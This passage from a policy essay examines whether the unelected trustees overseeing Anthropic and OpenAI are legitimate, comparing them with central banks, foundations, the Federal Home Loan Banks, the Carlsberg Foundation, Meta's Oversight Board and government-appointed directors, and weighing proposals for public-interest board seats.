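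This is a strong argument for keeping the trustees, but a weaker one for being satisfied with them. A council of nobles that restrains a king makes his subjects safer without giving them a vote. The trustees also hold power of their own. Anthropic's trustees could elect reckless directors, and OpenAI's could block a model that elected governments want for medical research.

Trustees get their authority from the company's owners, who agreed to give up some of their own. Founders and investors might claim an advantage over trustees because they own the company, but if ownership gives a right to control, the trustees have received part of that right by agreement.

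This also weakens a complaint from the investors' side. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call the trustees at both companies "self-appointed" and warn that they may do too much as well as too little, because they answer to nobody whose money they risk. That is a sensible warning to anyone thinking of buying shares, but it is a weaker objection to the trustees' right to their power, because Anthropic described the trust in its prospectus and nobody had to invest. Investors have consented to the trustees, unlike the owner of a hospital whose computers are attacked by a rogue model.

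Consent of this kind can justify the trustees' power over investors, but not over anyone else. Property rights do not normally include a right to endanger other people, so owners could not pass such a right on to trustees. If the trustees allow a dangerous model to be released, the shareholders' approval of the arrangement does not excuse them.

### Whether good results can justify power

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input legitimacy, which a government gains from the people's participation, mainly through elections, and output legitimacy, which it gains from solving the people's problems well. He used the distinction to analyze the European Union, whose institutions are further from voters than national governments are.

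Trustees have almost no input legitimacy, which comes from public participation, so their defenders have to rely on output legitimacy, which comes from good results. For example, if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stopped a model that would have helped someone start an epidemic, few of the people it saved would object that its chair was unelected.

But the public has trouble judging trustees' results. When no disaster occurs, outsiders can't easily tell whether the trustees prevented one or there was no danger. Zico Kolter testified that there had been two formal requests for delay at OpenAI, but he did not explain what was at stake. The LTBT's influence on Anthropic is even harder to observe, because its trustees work by advising privately and choosing directors. If trustees base their authority on results, someone outside the organization needs to be able to see those results.

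The limited evidence gives mixed support. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes Altman's return in 2023 as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its early commitments. If employees and investors can overcome the trustees in the most important disputes, the trustees' good intentions have little effect on what they achieve.

People also disagree about which results are good. Suppose a new model would speed up cancer research but also put many office workers out of a job. A patient may want it released this month, while an accountant may want it delayed for years so she can retrain. Trustees can ask experts how large each effect would be, but no expert can tell them how to weigh one person's income against another's chance of survival. Good results are a better justification for preventing harms that nearly everyone fears than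 for choosing between people who want different things.

### Tucker's conditions for unelected power

Democracies already give great power to unelected people, including judges and central bankers. Ben Bernanke has been both chair of the Federal Reserve and a trustee of the LTBT. Two presidents nominated him to lead the Federal Reserve, the Senate confirmed him both times, and he had to testify regularly before Congress. To join the LTBT, he needed only the agreement of its sitting trustees.

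In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out when a democracy should give power to an unelected body such as a central bank. He starts from the problem that voters who dislike a government can vote it out without losing faith in the whole system, but they can't vote out a central banker.

*Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that expertise does not solve this problem, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. The better reason for independence is credible commitment, which means making a promise that others can believe. A government may sincerely promise low inflation, but before an election it will want to cut interest rates. Businesses expect this and raise prices in advance. A central banker who doesn't face the election, and whose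 reputation depends on keeping inflation low, can make the same promise more believably.

AI companies have a very similar problem. A chief executive may sincerely promise to delay a dangerous model, then be tempted to break that promise when a rival releases one. Trustees who own no shares feel less of that temptation, so this part of Tucker's reasoning favors them. His other conditions are harder to meet.

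| Tucker's condition | Anthropic's LTBT | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public broadly agrees on the purpose | On avoiding disasters, yes; on how fast to build AI, no | The same |
| Independence makes a promise more credible | Yes, since trustees hold no equity | Partly, since the Foundation's wealth depends on the company |
| The body makes no big choices about distribution or basic values | Doubtful, since it elects directors who make them | Doubtful for the board; more plausible for the safety committee |
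| A legislature sets a clear objective that people can monitor | No | No |
| Members deliberate and have one vote each | Probably, but the public does not see the votes | The same |
| The body publishes principles for using its discretion | The trust agreement was still private in early October 2026 | As of September 2026, OpenAI had not defined a safety and security decision |
| An elected assembly can monitor the body and change its powers | No special arrangement | No, though two elected attorneys general monitor OpenAI's promises |
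| The rules for emergencies are clear in advance | None known | None known beyond the power to halt a release |

Tucker wrote these conditions for public agencies. No legislature delegated anything to either group of trustees, so both fail regardless of the details. The comparison still shows which defects the companies or lawmakers could fix.

The most serious problem is the lack of a clear objective. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and anyone can check each month how close inflation is to it. Anthropic's trustees serve a purpose that the company wrote. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 certificate committed it to AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity," while later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit." The new wording is probably better, but outsiders can't use either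 version to tell whether a trustee has failed.

Vagueness also weakens the incentive trustees have to protect their reputations by doing the job well. Tucker's central banker behaves well partly because the public will think less of her if she misses her target. Bernanke has a great reputation to lose, which should make him a careful trustee. But if nobody knows what he was supposed to achieve or how he voted, doing the job badly can't damage his reputation.

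Many public agencies would fail this test too. Tucker complains that Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity," which could justify almost anything. But Congress can write the commission a better objective, while only Anthropic and its shareholders can do that for the LTBT, unless a legislature steps in.

Tucker's ban on big value choices separates the two groups of trustees more sharply. OpenAI's committee handles safety and security, which is closer to a central bank's single task. A legislature could narrow the task further by listing the dangerous abilities a model may have only with specified safeguards, and let the committee apply the rule. The committee would then do technical work within limits that elected officials had set.

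This is much harder to imagine for the LTBT, because the directors it chooses decide far more than safety. For example, Anthropic refused to remove terms from its contract with the US Defense Department that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for autonomous lethal weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk. In a student essay, *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, David Gantt (2026) calls such limits "undemocratic in origin" even if the company means well. A different board could drop these two limits, or impose others that their supporters would hate. There is no sign that the trustees decided the matter, but they choose directors who can decide future disputes.

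Tucker also recognizes the problem of secrecy from banking. Bank supervisors often refuse to publish what they know about a bank's health, so nobody can judge their work until the bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values. Similarly, in the summer of 2026 the public learned of the warning signs inside OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals, but trustees could still publish their votes on appointments or a count of the releases they had delayed.

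One of Tucker's rules is directly relevant to OpenAI's overlapping boards. If a central bank has several missions, he wants a separate committee for each, with most members of each committee serving on no other. Otherwise, the members will concentrate on whichever mission gets the most attention. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where revenue probably gets the most attention.

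Emergencies matter more for AI trustees than for most overseers. In 2023 Anthropic said it needed the trust because extreme events were possible, and that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. Tucker wants an agency to know before a crisis what it may do at the limits of its powers. If it is about to use them in a way that legislators never imagined, he thinks it should consult elected politicians, and he faults the European Central Bank for not doing so. Nothing Anthropic has published requires its trustees to contact anyone in government during an AI emergency. Such a duty would put little burden on the company and would involve someone with a public mandate in the decisions where a mandate matters most.

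The trustees have less public authority than central bankers and probably less independence, since they lack the protections that go with central bankers' power. Tucker counts a body as independent if its members have secure jobs, control their own policy instruments and do not depend on others for an annual budget. Anthropic's trustees serve for one year at a time, and OpenAI's committee relies on the company for staff and resources.

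### Bodies that nobody could elect

Tucker's conditions assume a legislature that can delegate. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which affect people in many countries but have no global electorate. They think the agreement of states is not enough to make such a body legitimate, but that it is unrealistic to hold it to the standards of a national democracy.

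Their alternative requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also avoid serious injustices, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and act in line with its stated goals and procedures. Finally, it must give outsiders enough reliable information to challenge both its conduct and the terms on which it is accountable.

Anthropic's trust does fairly well on some of these criteria. Nobody has accused it of serious injustice, and it is probably better for the public than leaving the founders unchecked. Whether democratic states consent to it is debatable. The United States allows the trust to exist, but this is weak evidence of consent because most things are allowed by default. OpenAI can at least point to reviews by the two attorneys general.

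The trust does worse at following its stated design. It went months in 2026 without its promised board majority, and it has no trustee from AI safety, the field Anthropic put first. Neither lapse is scandalous, but such lapses matter more for a body whose legitimacy depends on keeping its promises than for an elected one.

The trust's greatest failing is its lack of public information, because the agreement that sets out how the trustees are held accountable is unpublished. Publishing it would be quicker than appointing another distinguished trustee and would do more for the trust's legitimacy.

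Critics may reply that Anthropic doesn't deserve the easier standard. Keohane later adapted it for places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. The United States has both, and Congress could write a mandate for AI trustees. This is a good reply for Americans, but a farmer in Indonesia would not gain a vote if Congress acted, and the Indonesian government has no practical way to instruct Anthropic's board. The easier standard is therefore reasonable for the trustees' relation to people abroad, but it doesn't excuse American lawmakers for failing to write a mandate.

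Trustees could be closer to the people affected without being elected. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos serve on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about content on its platforms. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they call for overseers who come from many regions and cultures and whose decisions bind the company. They also want overseers to publish their decisions and apply standards that the company cannot change at its convenience. Their own board relies on international human rights law for such standards. Their proposal deserves some skepticism because it resembles the institution they serve on, but it identifies real weaknesses in the LTBT, including its narrow American membership.

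Diversity would improve the trustees' knowledge more than their authority. If Anthropic's four trustees appointed a doctor from Lagos to the empty seat, she might notice risks that the others missed. But Nigerians would not have chosen her and could not remove her. Yoshino and Lemos would let the overseers control their own membership, so they too propose something less than a public mandate.

Steven Bernstein argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (2011) that the requirements for legitimacy depend partly on which communities must accept an institution's authority. This may help explain why companies have not gone further. Anthropic needs its investors and employees to accept the trust because it cannot operate without them, but it can operate for a long time without asking Nigerians whether they accept it.

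### The power of foundations and the Rockefeller charter

OpenAI's trustees hold a second kind of unelected power because they control one of the world's richest charities. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, makes the best-known case against such power in his book *Just Giving*. In an article that Pocket republished, he describes big philanthropy as "unaccountable, non-transparent, donor-directed, perpetual, and tax-subsidized." Most of this description fits the OpenAI Foundation, though early donors such as Elon Musk do not direct it. The foundation is also more powerful than those Reich had in mind, because it can choose who runs a leading AI company as well as give money away.

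Reich does not want to abolish foundations. Boston Review's *Co-opting Nonprofits* quotes his concession that a "plutocratic tempering of government orthodoxy" may be better than none, but doubts that it helps much when philanthropists and political donors are often the same people. In his book, Reich also values foundations for funding long, risky experiments that neither companies nor politicians would pay for. Voters can later adopt what works and ignore the rest. This defense works for a vaccine trial or a new kind of school, but it is much weaker for a decision to release a dangerous model, which voters may have no chance to reverse.

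Another reply, Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, holds that Reich's idea of accountability is too formal. It compares foundations to federal judges, who hold their jobs for life but still respond to public opinion. Trustees surely do too, but judges publish their reasons and are appointed by elected politicians. Informal pressure on AI trustees comes mostly from people they meet, such as executives and colleagues, so the company has more influence over them than the public does.

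Americans fought over these questions more than a century ago, when John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation. *Democracy & Philanthropy* (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski, 2013), a history that the foundation published for its centenary, describes the dispute. Senator Jacob Gallinger introduced the bill in March 1910, while the government was trying to break up Standard Oil. Rockefeller had set aside about $50 million in the company's stock, but rumors put the gift at $1 billion, more than the federal budget. The foundation's proposed purposes included "any and all of the elements of human progress," which is as broad as anything in an AI company's charter.

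Edward Devine, a prominent figure in American charity, wanted the government to help choose the trustees. Rockefeller's lawyer, Starr Murphy, objected that officials on the board would face pressure from their constituents to make particular grants. He added that Congress did not need to appoint anyone because it could amend or repeal the charter at any time.

The bill stalled anyway, and in 1911 Rockefeller's side offered much more. The new version capped the foundation's assets at about $100 million, made it spend all its income, and required it to spend its capital after 50 years, or 100 with the approval of Congress and two-thirds of the directors. It also let a majority of nine people veto any new trustee:

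- the president of the United States
- the chief justice
- the president of the Senate
- the speaker of the House
- the presidents of Harvard, Yale, Columbia, Johns Hopkins and the University of Chicago

The veto was a weaker public check than the grand titles suggest. Blocking a candidate would have taken five of the nine votes, so the five university presidents could have done it alone, but the four public officials could not. One of those presidents ran a university that Rockefeller had endowed. The veto would also have let the nine only reject the trustees' choices, not make their own.

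Opponents were not satisfied. In February 1911 Attorney General George Wickersham warned President Taft that such power in so few hands "might be in the highest degree corrupt in its influence." The House passed the bill by 152 votes to 65 in January 1913, and a Senate committee approved it by 10 to 4, but the session ended before the full Senate voted. Rockefeller's advisers turned to New York, which chartered the foundation in May. The New York charter left out all the concessions, including the cap, the time limit and the veto, as well as Congress's express power to change or end the charter.

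So the people who most wanted public control ended up with less than they had already won on paper. They could not have known this in 1911, and the veto might have achieved little. But Rockefeller could take his foundation to another legislature, and AI companies can similarly choose where to incorporate. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI in 2025 instead accepted imperfect promises while they still had leverage.

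Murphy's point about repeal was that a legislature can hold unelected people to account without choosing them if it can take their powers away. This is a real threat to a foundation's trustees, since repeal would stop their grants. It would work badly against AI trustees, because if Congress abolished the LTBT for being too timid, Anthropic's founders would have more freedom than before. A legislature that wanted to use this threat would have to decide in advance who would take over the trustees' powers.

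### Trustees and legislation

Trustees might be a reasonable stopgap if the real problem is a lack of public law. Jade Leung made an early case for company leadership in a 2018 talk, *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*. She gave the usual reasons for looking to states, including the belief that only states are legitimate political authorities, but argued that states were poorly equipped to govern AI. Yoshino and Lemos call legislation essential but slow. A company can add a trustee or delay a model in a week, while a law may take years to pass and be outdated by then.

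A stopgap can also become an excuse for delaying public rules. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom Kevin Frazier (2026) interviewed in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, studies companies' promises to serve people other than shareholders. In a 2020 *Cornell Law Review* article, he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that such promises would make executives less accountable to shareholders without protecting anyone else much. They also warned that the promises would raise false hopes and so delay laws that might really help. Gantt similarly argues that Anthropic's contract terms have become a substitute for public rules.

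The trust partly addresses Bebchuk and Tallarita's criticism because it gives votes to people who own no shares, whereas ordinary promises to stakeholders leave the same executives in charge. Their warning about delay is harder to answer. Nobody knows whether American lawmakers would have done more if Anthropic and OpenAI had no trustees, and Amodei still asks for regulation even though he has a trust to point to. Better evidence would come from how each company responds when a legislature proposes to take over part of its trustees' job, for example by letting a public regulator halt a release. If a company supported such a bill, it would be easier to believe that its trustees are a stopgap.

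## Public-interest directors

A public-interest director represents the public rather than the shareholders, no matter who appoints her. Putting one on an AI company's board would give the public a voice there without abolishing the company's trustees, though she might have only one vote.

American lawyers debated public-interest directors in the 1970s. In his 1975 book *Where the Law Ends*, Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed general public directors for the largest companies and special public directors for companies with a particular problem, such as a record of breaking the law. *Reflections on Public Interest Directors*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, doubted that the idea's time had come but said it could "no longer be ignored." Congress never required such directors at ordinary companies. Courts came closer to Stone's special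 directors during the 1970s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission often asked judges to install new directors at companies it had sued.

Opponents argued that a board serving several groups answers to none of them, and that investors would move their money to countries with friendlier rules. Anthropic's listing is some evidence against the second objection, since investors bought its shares despite having little control. The first is harder to dismiss, and whether it holds depends on how a company or legislature designs the directors' job.

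### Selection, duties and powers

The company, its employees, an outside institution, a panel of citizens or a government could select a public-interest director, though selection by a government raises other problems. Each selector has different interests, and the director will know whose support she needs to keep her seat.

A public-interest director's legal duties limit what she can do. A director of an ordinary Delaware company owes her duties to the company and its shareholders, even if someone else appointed her. She can't sacrifice their returns just because the public would gain. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, so their directors have more room to consider the public. But a director usually has to keep the company's secrets, so she may learn that a model is dangerous and be unable to tell the people she represents.

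Her powers beyond voting may therefore matter more than her vote. Delaware already lets any director inspect a company's books and records for a purpose related to her position. A charter or a statute could add:

- a budget for her own staff
- the right to put an item on the board's agenda
- the right to a written answer from management
- permission to warn a regulator or an attorney general in confidence

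Permission to warn an official would be especially useful at OpenAI, whose agreement with California does not require it to report a safety incident when it happens.

### The Federal Home Loan Banks

For decades, the United States has required the Federal Home Loan Banks to have public-interest directors. These regional lenders make cheap loans to the banks, credit unions and insurers that own them. Congress created the system in 1932 to support housing, and it now holds over $1 trillion in assets, according to *The GSE Public-Private Hybrid Model Flunks Again* (Layton, 2024). Like Anthropic and OpenAI, the Home Loan Banks have private owners who want a return, but their mission is supposed to benefit other people.

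GAO's *Federal Home Loan Banks* (2015), a report by Congress's audit agency, sets out how the rules for their boards have changed.

| Law | Directors from member firms | Other directors | Who chooses the others | Seats for consumer or community interests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1932 | 9 | 2 | The regulator | None required |
| 1989 | 8 | 6 | The regulator | 2, for people from organizations that represent those interests |
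| 2008 | A majority | At least 40% | Each bank's board nominates, and member firms elect | At least 2, for people with more than four years' experience of representing those interests |

The Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Federal Home Loan Bank Boards of Directors* (2009) records that some Federal Home Loan Banks wanted to decide for themselves how many public-interest directors to have beyond the required two. The agency, which regulates the banks, gave them that choice. In 2014, GAO counted 26 public-interest directors among the 12 banks' 189 directors, two more than the legal minimum of 24. One of the 26 chaired a board, in Pittsburgh.

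The 2008 law let the banks choose the directors who were supposed to represent the public. GAO reported that directors and bank representatives generally liked the change because boards could find candidates with the skills they needed. That is a real advantage, but most of the people who praised the change had gained control of the choice. The previous system had problems too. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Election of FHLBank Directors Is Partisan Affair* describes a session at which the regulator appointed 25 directors while Democrats challenged every candidate.

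Defining who counts as a representative of the public has also been hard. FHFA's *Federal Home Loan Bank System Boards of Directors and Executive Management* (2024) proposed a stricter regulation. It would have required candidates to have personally advocated for consumers or the community, or acted primarily for their benefit, in their work. Belonging to an organization with that purpose would not have been enough. FHFA already gave this guidance on its application form, and it argued that the other directors represented the industry more than adequately. It withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to its *Enterprise Liquidity Requirements; Federal Home Loan Bank System Boards of Directors* (2025).

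Nobody seems to have measured what these directors have achieved, and the record of the banks they sit on is discouraging. Layton argues that the banks drifted from their mission toward profit, and cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that they would receive $6.9 billion in subsidies in fiscal 2024. Most of their chief executives earned at least $2 million a year, while the president of the much larger Federal Reserve Bank of New York earned $430,000. The banks also lent more than $60 billion to large regional banks that soon failed, which angered members of Congress who thought the money should have supported housing.

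The banks' trade body, the Council of Federal Home Loan Banks, has a more favorable view. Its *New Urban Institute Study Finds FHLBank System Deployed $147.2 Billion* (2026) reports that the money went into housing and community programs over ten years. The figure doesn't show what the directors contributed, because the law requires some of this spending regardless of how they vote. The banks' drift doesn't show that the directors were useless either, since the banks might have drifted further without them. The record shows at most that two seats on a board of 14 or more did not prevent the behavior that critics complain about.

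Two other features of the system are probably better models for an AI company. Each bank must normally set aside 10% of the previous year's earnings for affordable housing, and anyone can check whether it has. Each bank also has an advisory council of 7 to 15 people from community and nonprofit organizations, who meet the board's representatives at least quarterly. The council has no vote, but it sends its own analysis of the bank's lending directly to the regulator every year.

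A regulator that has lost the power to appoint directors can still change a board by cutting seats. In 2025 FHFA's new head, Bill Pulte, ordered cuts to the boards of nine of the 11 Federal Home Loan Banks. According to American Banker's *Pulte slashes Federal Home Loan Bank board seats*, the banks in New York, Chicago and San Francisco lost the most seats, four each. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told the outlet that the boards may have grown bloated, but that Pulte had lost the benefit of the doubt by pursuing the president's enemies. If an AI company's charter guarantees a public-interest director, it should therefore also specify who can abolish the seat.

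### Stock exchanges and brokers

Stock exchanges and brokers' associations in the United States write and enforce rules for their own members. Federal law requires them to have at least one director who represents investors and the companies that issue shares and has no ties to a broker. Many have gone much further. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, must have more public governors than industry governors on its board. But the board appoints the public governors, so FINRA's board resembles the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) more than a body with a public mandate.

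Adding public directors to a board does not guarantee close oversight. They held half of the elected seats on the New York Stock Exchange's board in 2003, when the exchange disclosed a $139.5 million pay package that the board had approved for its chairman, Richard Grasso. The pay committee's chair, H. Carl McCall, was a public director and former New York State comptroller, so he had the credentials and the position to object. Grasso resigned within weeks of the disclosure, which had more effect than the public directors' oversight.

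### The Carlsberg Foundation

The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses the board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg and gives grants, mainly for science. J.C. Jacobsen, who founded Carlsberg, set up the foundation in 1876 and asked the academy to supply its five board members. He believed that the academy was uniquely free of "all foreign, non-scientific motives and influences," according to a letter quoted in the Carlsberg Foundation's *The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters* (2024).

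The academy's ordinary members, about three-quarters of its roughly 500 members, elect the foundation's board from among themselves. Three seats go to natural scientists and two to scholars in the humanities and social sciences (Carlsberg Foundation, *Board of directors*, 2025). In May 2023 the members elected Kim Ryholt, a professor of Egyptology, to a term from January 2024 to the end of 2028. He replaced a colleague who had reached the age limit for board members (Carlsberg Foundation, 2023).

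Carlsberg's arrangement protects a difficult board member better than the LTBT's does. An Anthropic trustee needs her fellow trustees to renew her term every year, while a Carlsberg board member serves for five years and then needs votes from an electorate of several hundred people outside the boardroom. An executive could win over three or four trustees much more easily than that electorate.

The academy also keeps some power over the board after the election, because it approves the members' pay and must consent to any change in the foundation's charter. A separate government body, the Danish Business Authority, supervises the foundation, so the academy does not have to do that as well as elect the board.

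But the academy has a reason not to be too demanding. The foundation's board decides the size of an annual grant to the academy, and the foundation lets the academy use part of its headquarters for free. The academy therefore depends partly on the people it elects for money. Some of that money comes from a brewery, so scholars who want more of it have an interest in the company's profits. This is fairly harmless when the company sells beer, but it would be a serious weakness if the company's most profitable product might be dangerous.

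Outside selection doesn't separate the Carlsberg Foundation's board from the company's either. Majken Schultz, who chairs the foundation, is also deputy chair of the company's supervisory board, and Carlsberg Group's *Supervisory Board* lists her as non-independent. Existing members of the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, which selects the foundation's board, elect the academy's new members, so the Danish public has no more say in who controls Carlsberg than the American public has in who joins the LTBT.

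The system works partly because the selector's expertise matches the job, since scientists know a great deal about which research deserves money. A comparable selector for an AI company would have to understand AI safety, be large enough to resist persuasion, and not need the company's money. A national academy of sciences might meet the first two conditions, but many of its computer scientists would have worked for AI companies or taken research funding from them. An academy that wanted the role should publish those ties and bar members with such ties from voting on the appointment.

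### Google's council and Meta's Oversight Board

Companies have also created outside bodies to advise or overrule them without giving anyone a seat on the board. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics that could give advice but not block a product. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the head of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had held a meeting.

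Google had chosen council members with different political views, which is reasonable for a body meant to represent the public. But nobody outside the company had helped choose them, so when employees objected, Google could not point to anyone else who had selected them. The council also had no charter that made it hard to abolish. Public-interest directors are similarly unprotected if the company can dismiss them at the first controversy.

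Meta gave its Oversight Board much better protection. The company put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board's work, and the trustees can't remove members over their decisions in cases. Meta must follow the board's rulings on particular posts, but not its wider policy recommendations. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticized the company for making these changes hastily.

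The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a deleted post but can't stop Meta from rewriting the rule behind the deletion. An AI company could copy this design and let outsiders rule on whether a chatbot should have refused a particular question, while its managers kept every decision about which models to train. Secure funding and binding rulings are valuable only if the overseers' authority covers the decisions that can hurt people. In that respect the Oversight Board has less power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

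Meta also chose the first trustees and helped choose the first members, although the board and the trustees choose later members. The arrangement is a reasonable way to start such a body, but it then relies on the same kind of internal selection that critics dislike at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Proposals for AI companies

Sam Altman made one of the earliest proposals for letting the public choose an AI company's overseers. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI, then a small nonprofit with no widely used product, never held the election.

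AI companies have asked the public how models should behave, but not who should govern the companies. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. That same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, invited about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a chatbot. These experiments suggest that ordinary people can help set rules for AI, but the companies decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

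OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 was a better opportunity, because two attorneys general had leverage over who would control the company. Most of the public argument concerned the nonprofit's power and money. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, wanted an independent charity to receive OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain compared eight features of the old, proposed and final structures. These included how many directors must be independent of the company, but not whether anyone outside the company should select a director. OpenAI also convened a commission to advise its nonprofit. The commission consulted community groups and reported in July 2025, but OpenAI had chosen the members, and their recommendations did not bind the company.

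The attorneys general let the Foundation choose the two directors who serve only on its board. They could have asked that an outside institution appoint one of them. That would have been a much smaller demand than continued nonprofit control, which they secured, and it would have given OpenAI's trustees at least one colleague they had not chosen themselves.

Employees could also choose directors. They know more about the models than any outside director, and they might hear about a safety problem first. Germany has long required large companies to give workers seats on their supervisory boards. In a 2021 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that exempted newly formed German stock corporations from giving workers a third of the seats. They compared companies founded just before and just after the reform. Worker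 representation did not raise wages relative to other firms or clearly affect profits, but it increased investment in buildings and equipment.

This evidence should ease the fear that a minority of directors with different loyalties will ruin a company. It also suggests that such directors may not gain much for the people they represent, since the workers' pay did not rise. Employees who own stock in an AI company are also a poor substitute for the public. A director chosen by employees would be most useful for bringing staff warnings to the board.

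### What one seat could change

Whether a lone public-interest director is always outvoted depends on which seat she holds. Suppose the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board and the founders can fill the other three. A company or legislature could create one public-interest seat in several ways.

| Where the seat comes from | Trust's directors | Founders' choices | Public-interest directors | Effect |
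| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of the trust's seats | 3 | 3 | 1 | She decides whenever the two groups disagree |
| One of the founders' seats | 4 | 2 | 1 | The trust's directors can still win alone |
| A new eighth seat | 4 | 3 | 1 | The trust's directors lose their majority |

Adding an eighth seat for a public-interest director would leave the trust with four of eight votes, so it could no longer count on controlling the board. If the new director sided with the founders, the board would tie 4–4. The change could therefore weaken Anthropic's existing overseers, even though it is meant to strengthen oversight and seems the mildest reform because nobody has to give up a seat.

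A seat among the trustees would avoid this problem. The LTBT has an empty fifth seat, and filling it would not change the company's board. The new trustee would also have one vote in five rather than one in seven, and would help choose most of the directors. At OpenAI, the equivalent would be a seat on the Foundation's board and its safety committee, where the appointee could question a release before it happened.

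A lone director can also influence a board without winning any votes. She can ask for a document nobody else has requested, or insist that the minutes record her objection. Her colleagues may prepare more carefully because she is there. But managers who distrust her may make decisions before the meeting, and directors friendly to them may stop speaking openly in front of her. Rights to information and staff would help more with decisions made before the meeting than with directors' reluctance to speak.

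The vagueness of "the public interest" is harder to fix. A director who represents everyone could honestly support or oppose the same model release, and neither position would show that she had failed at her job. If she answers only to her conscience, her appointment just adds one more person's opinions to the board.

A public-interest director would be easier to judge if the job came with specific tasks. For example, she could certify every year that the company had told its trustees about each serious safety incident, and explain publicly if she couldn't. A director whose job included reading incident reports might not have understood the early warnings at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, but whoever selected her could have asked afterward whether she had read the reports. Writing such tasks into the charter would also reduce the old worry about directors who answer to nobody.

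People will want to influence whoever chooses a public-interest director. A company could fund an academy's research or hire its leading members. An elected assembly would attract lobbyists, and a public vote would attract advertising. After 2008, the Home Loan Banks did not need to lobby a separate selector, because the law let their own boards and owners choose these directors.

A panel of citizens drawn by lot would be harder to influence in advance, because the company would not know whom to lobby until the panel met. Officials could choose 100 people at random, give them a week to review a list of qualified candidates and hear from experts on several sides, and then let them vote. Most members would know little about AI at the start, so whoever wrote the list would have great influence, and the company should have no part in writing it.

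The citizens' panel would disband after its vote, leaving nobody to ask the director three years later why she had approved a dangerous model. Recalling the same citizens once a year to question her would solve that, but the company would then know who they were.

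## Government-appointed seats

A government could appoint a public-interest director directly. Voters would then have some control over her through the officials who appointed her, which they would not have if an academy chose her. But those officials would also gain influence over the company, and they may have goals unrelated to its mission.

A seat on a private board gives a government information, a voice and usually a vote. The information is probably the most useful. Regulators can demand documents, but they have to know what to ask for, and they often hear about a decision only after the company has made it. A director reads the board's papers before the meeting, though how much the government learns from them depends on whether she has permission to pass the information on. She can also warn her colleagues, for example that a planned release would break a promise to regulators. Her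 vote matters only when the board is divided or the government has many seats. A state that mainly wants to block certain decisions can hold a special share with a veto and have nobody on the board.

### Four American precedents

| Company | Government appointees | Powers | What they achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Union Pacific, a railroad | 2 directors from 1862, then 5 of 20 from 1864 | A vote, places on every committee, and a duty to report to the interior secretary | Some useful reports, but they did not stop a huge fraud |
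| COMSAT, a satellite company | 3 of 15 directors from 1962 | The same vote as other directors | No well-known effect on any decision |
| Fannie Mae, a mortgage company | 5 directors from 1968, later on a board of 18 | The same vote as other directors | They did not prevent an accounting scandal |
| AIG, an insurer | 3 trustees from 2009, none of them on the board | Nearly 80% of the shareholders' votes | They helped replace much of the board |

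Congress gave the Union Pacific land and lent it government bonds to help build the first transcontinental railroad, so it wanted to know what the company did with them. From 1864 the directors appointed by the government had to inspect the line and answer the interior secretary's questions. They could not own stock in the railroad.

The railroad's insiders got around these safeguards. They owned a construction firm, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railroad pay it inflated prices. One of them, Congressman Oakes Ames, sold shares in the firm cheaply to other members of Congress. James Brooks, a congressman and government director of the railroad, also obtained shares, and in 1873 the House censured both men. The ban on owning stock covered the railroad but not its contractor. A similar rule for an AI company's government director would also need to cover its chip suppliers, cloud providers and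 competitors.

Some government directors took the job seriously. Jesse Williams, an engineer, reported on the cost and quality of construction. But the five government directors could not stop contracts that the other 15 directors wanted, and some of the politicians who might have acted on a warning owned Crédit Mobilier shares.

COMSAT's government seats were part of a political compromise. Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, explains that Congress refused to give the satellite system to the telephone and telegraph companies alone but rejected any government ownership. It created COMSAT as a private company and let the president appoint three of its directors with the Senate's consent. Lyndon Johnson chose General Motors chairman Frederic Donner, union leader George Meany and University of California president Clark Kerr.

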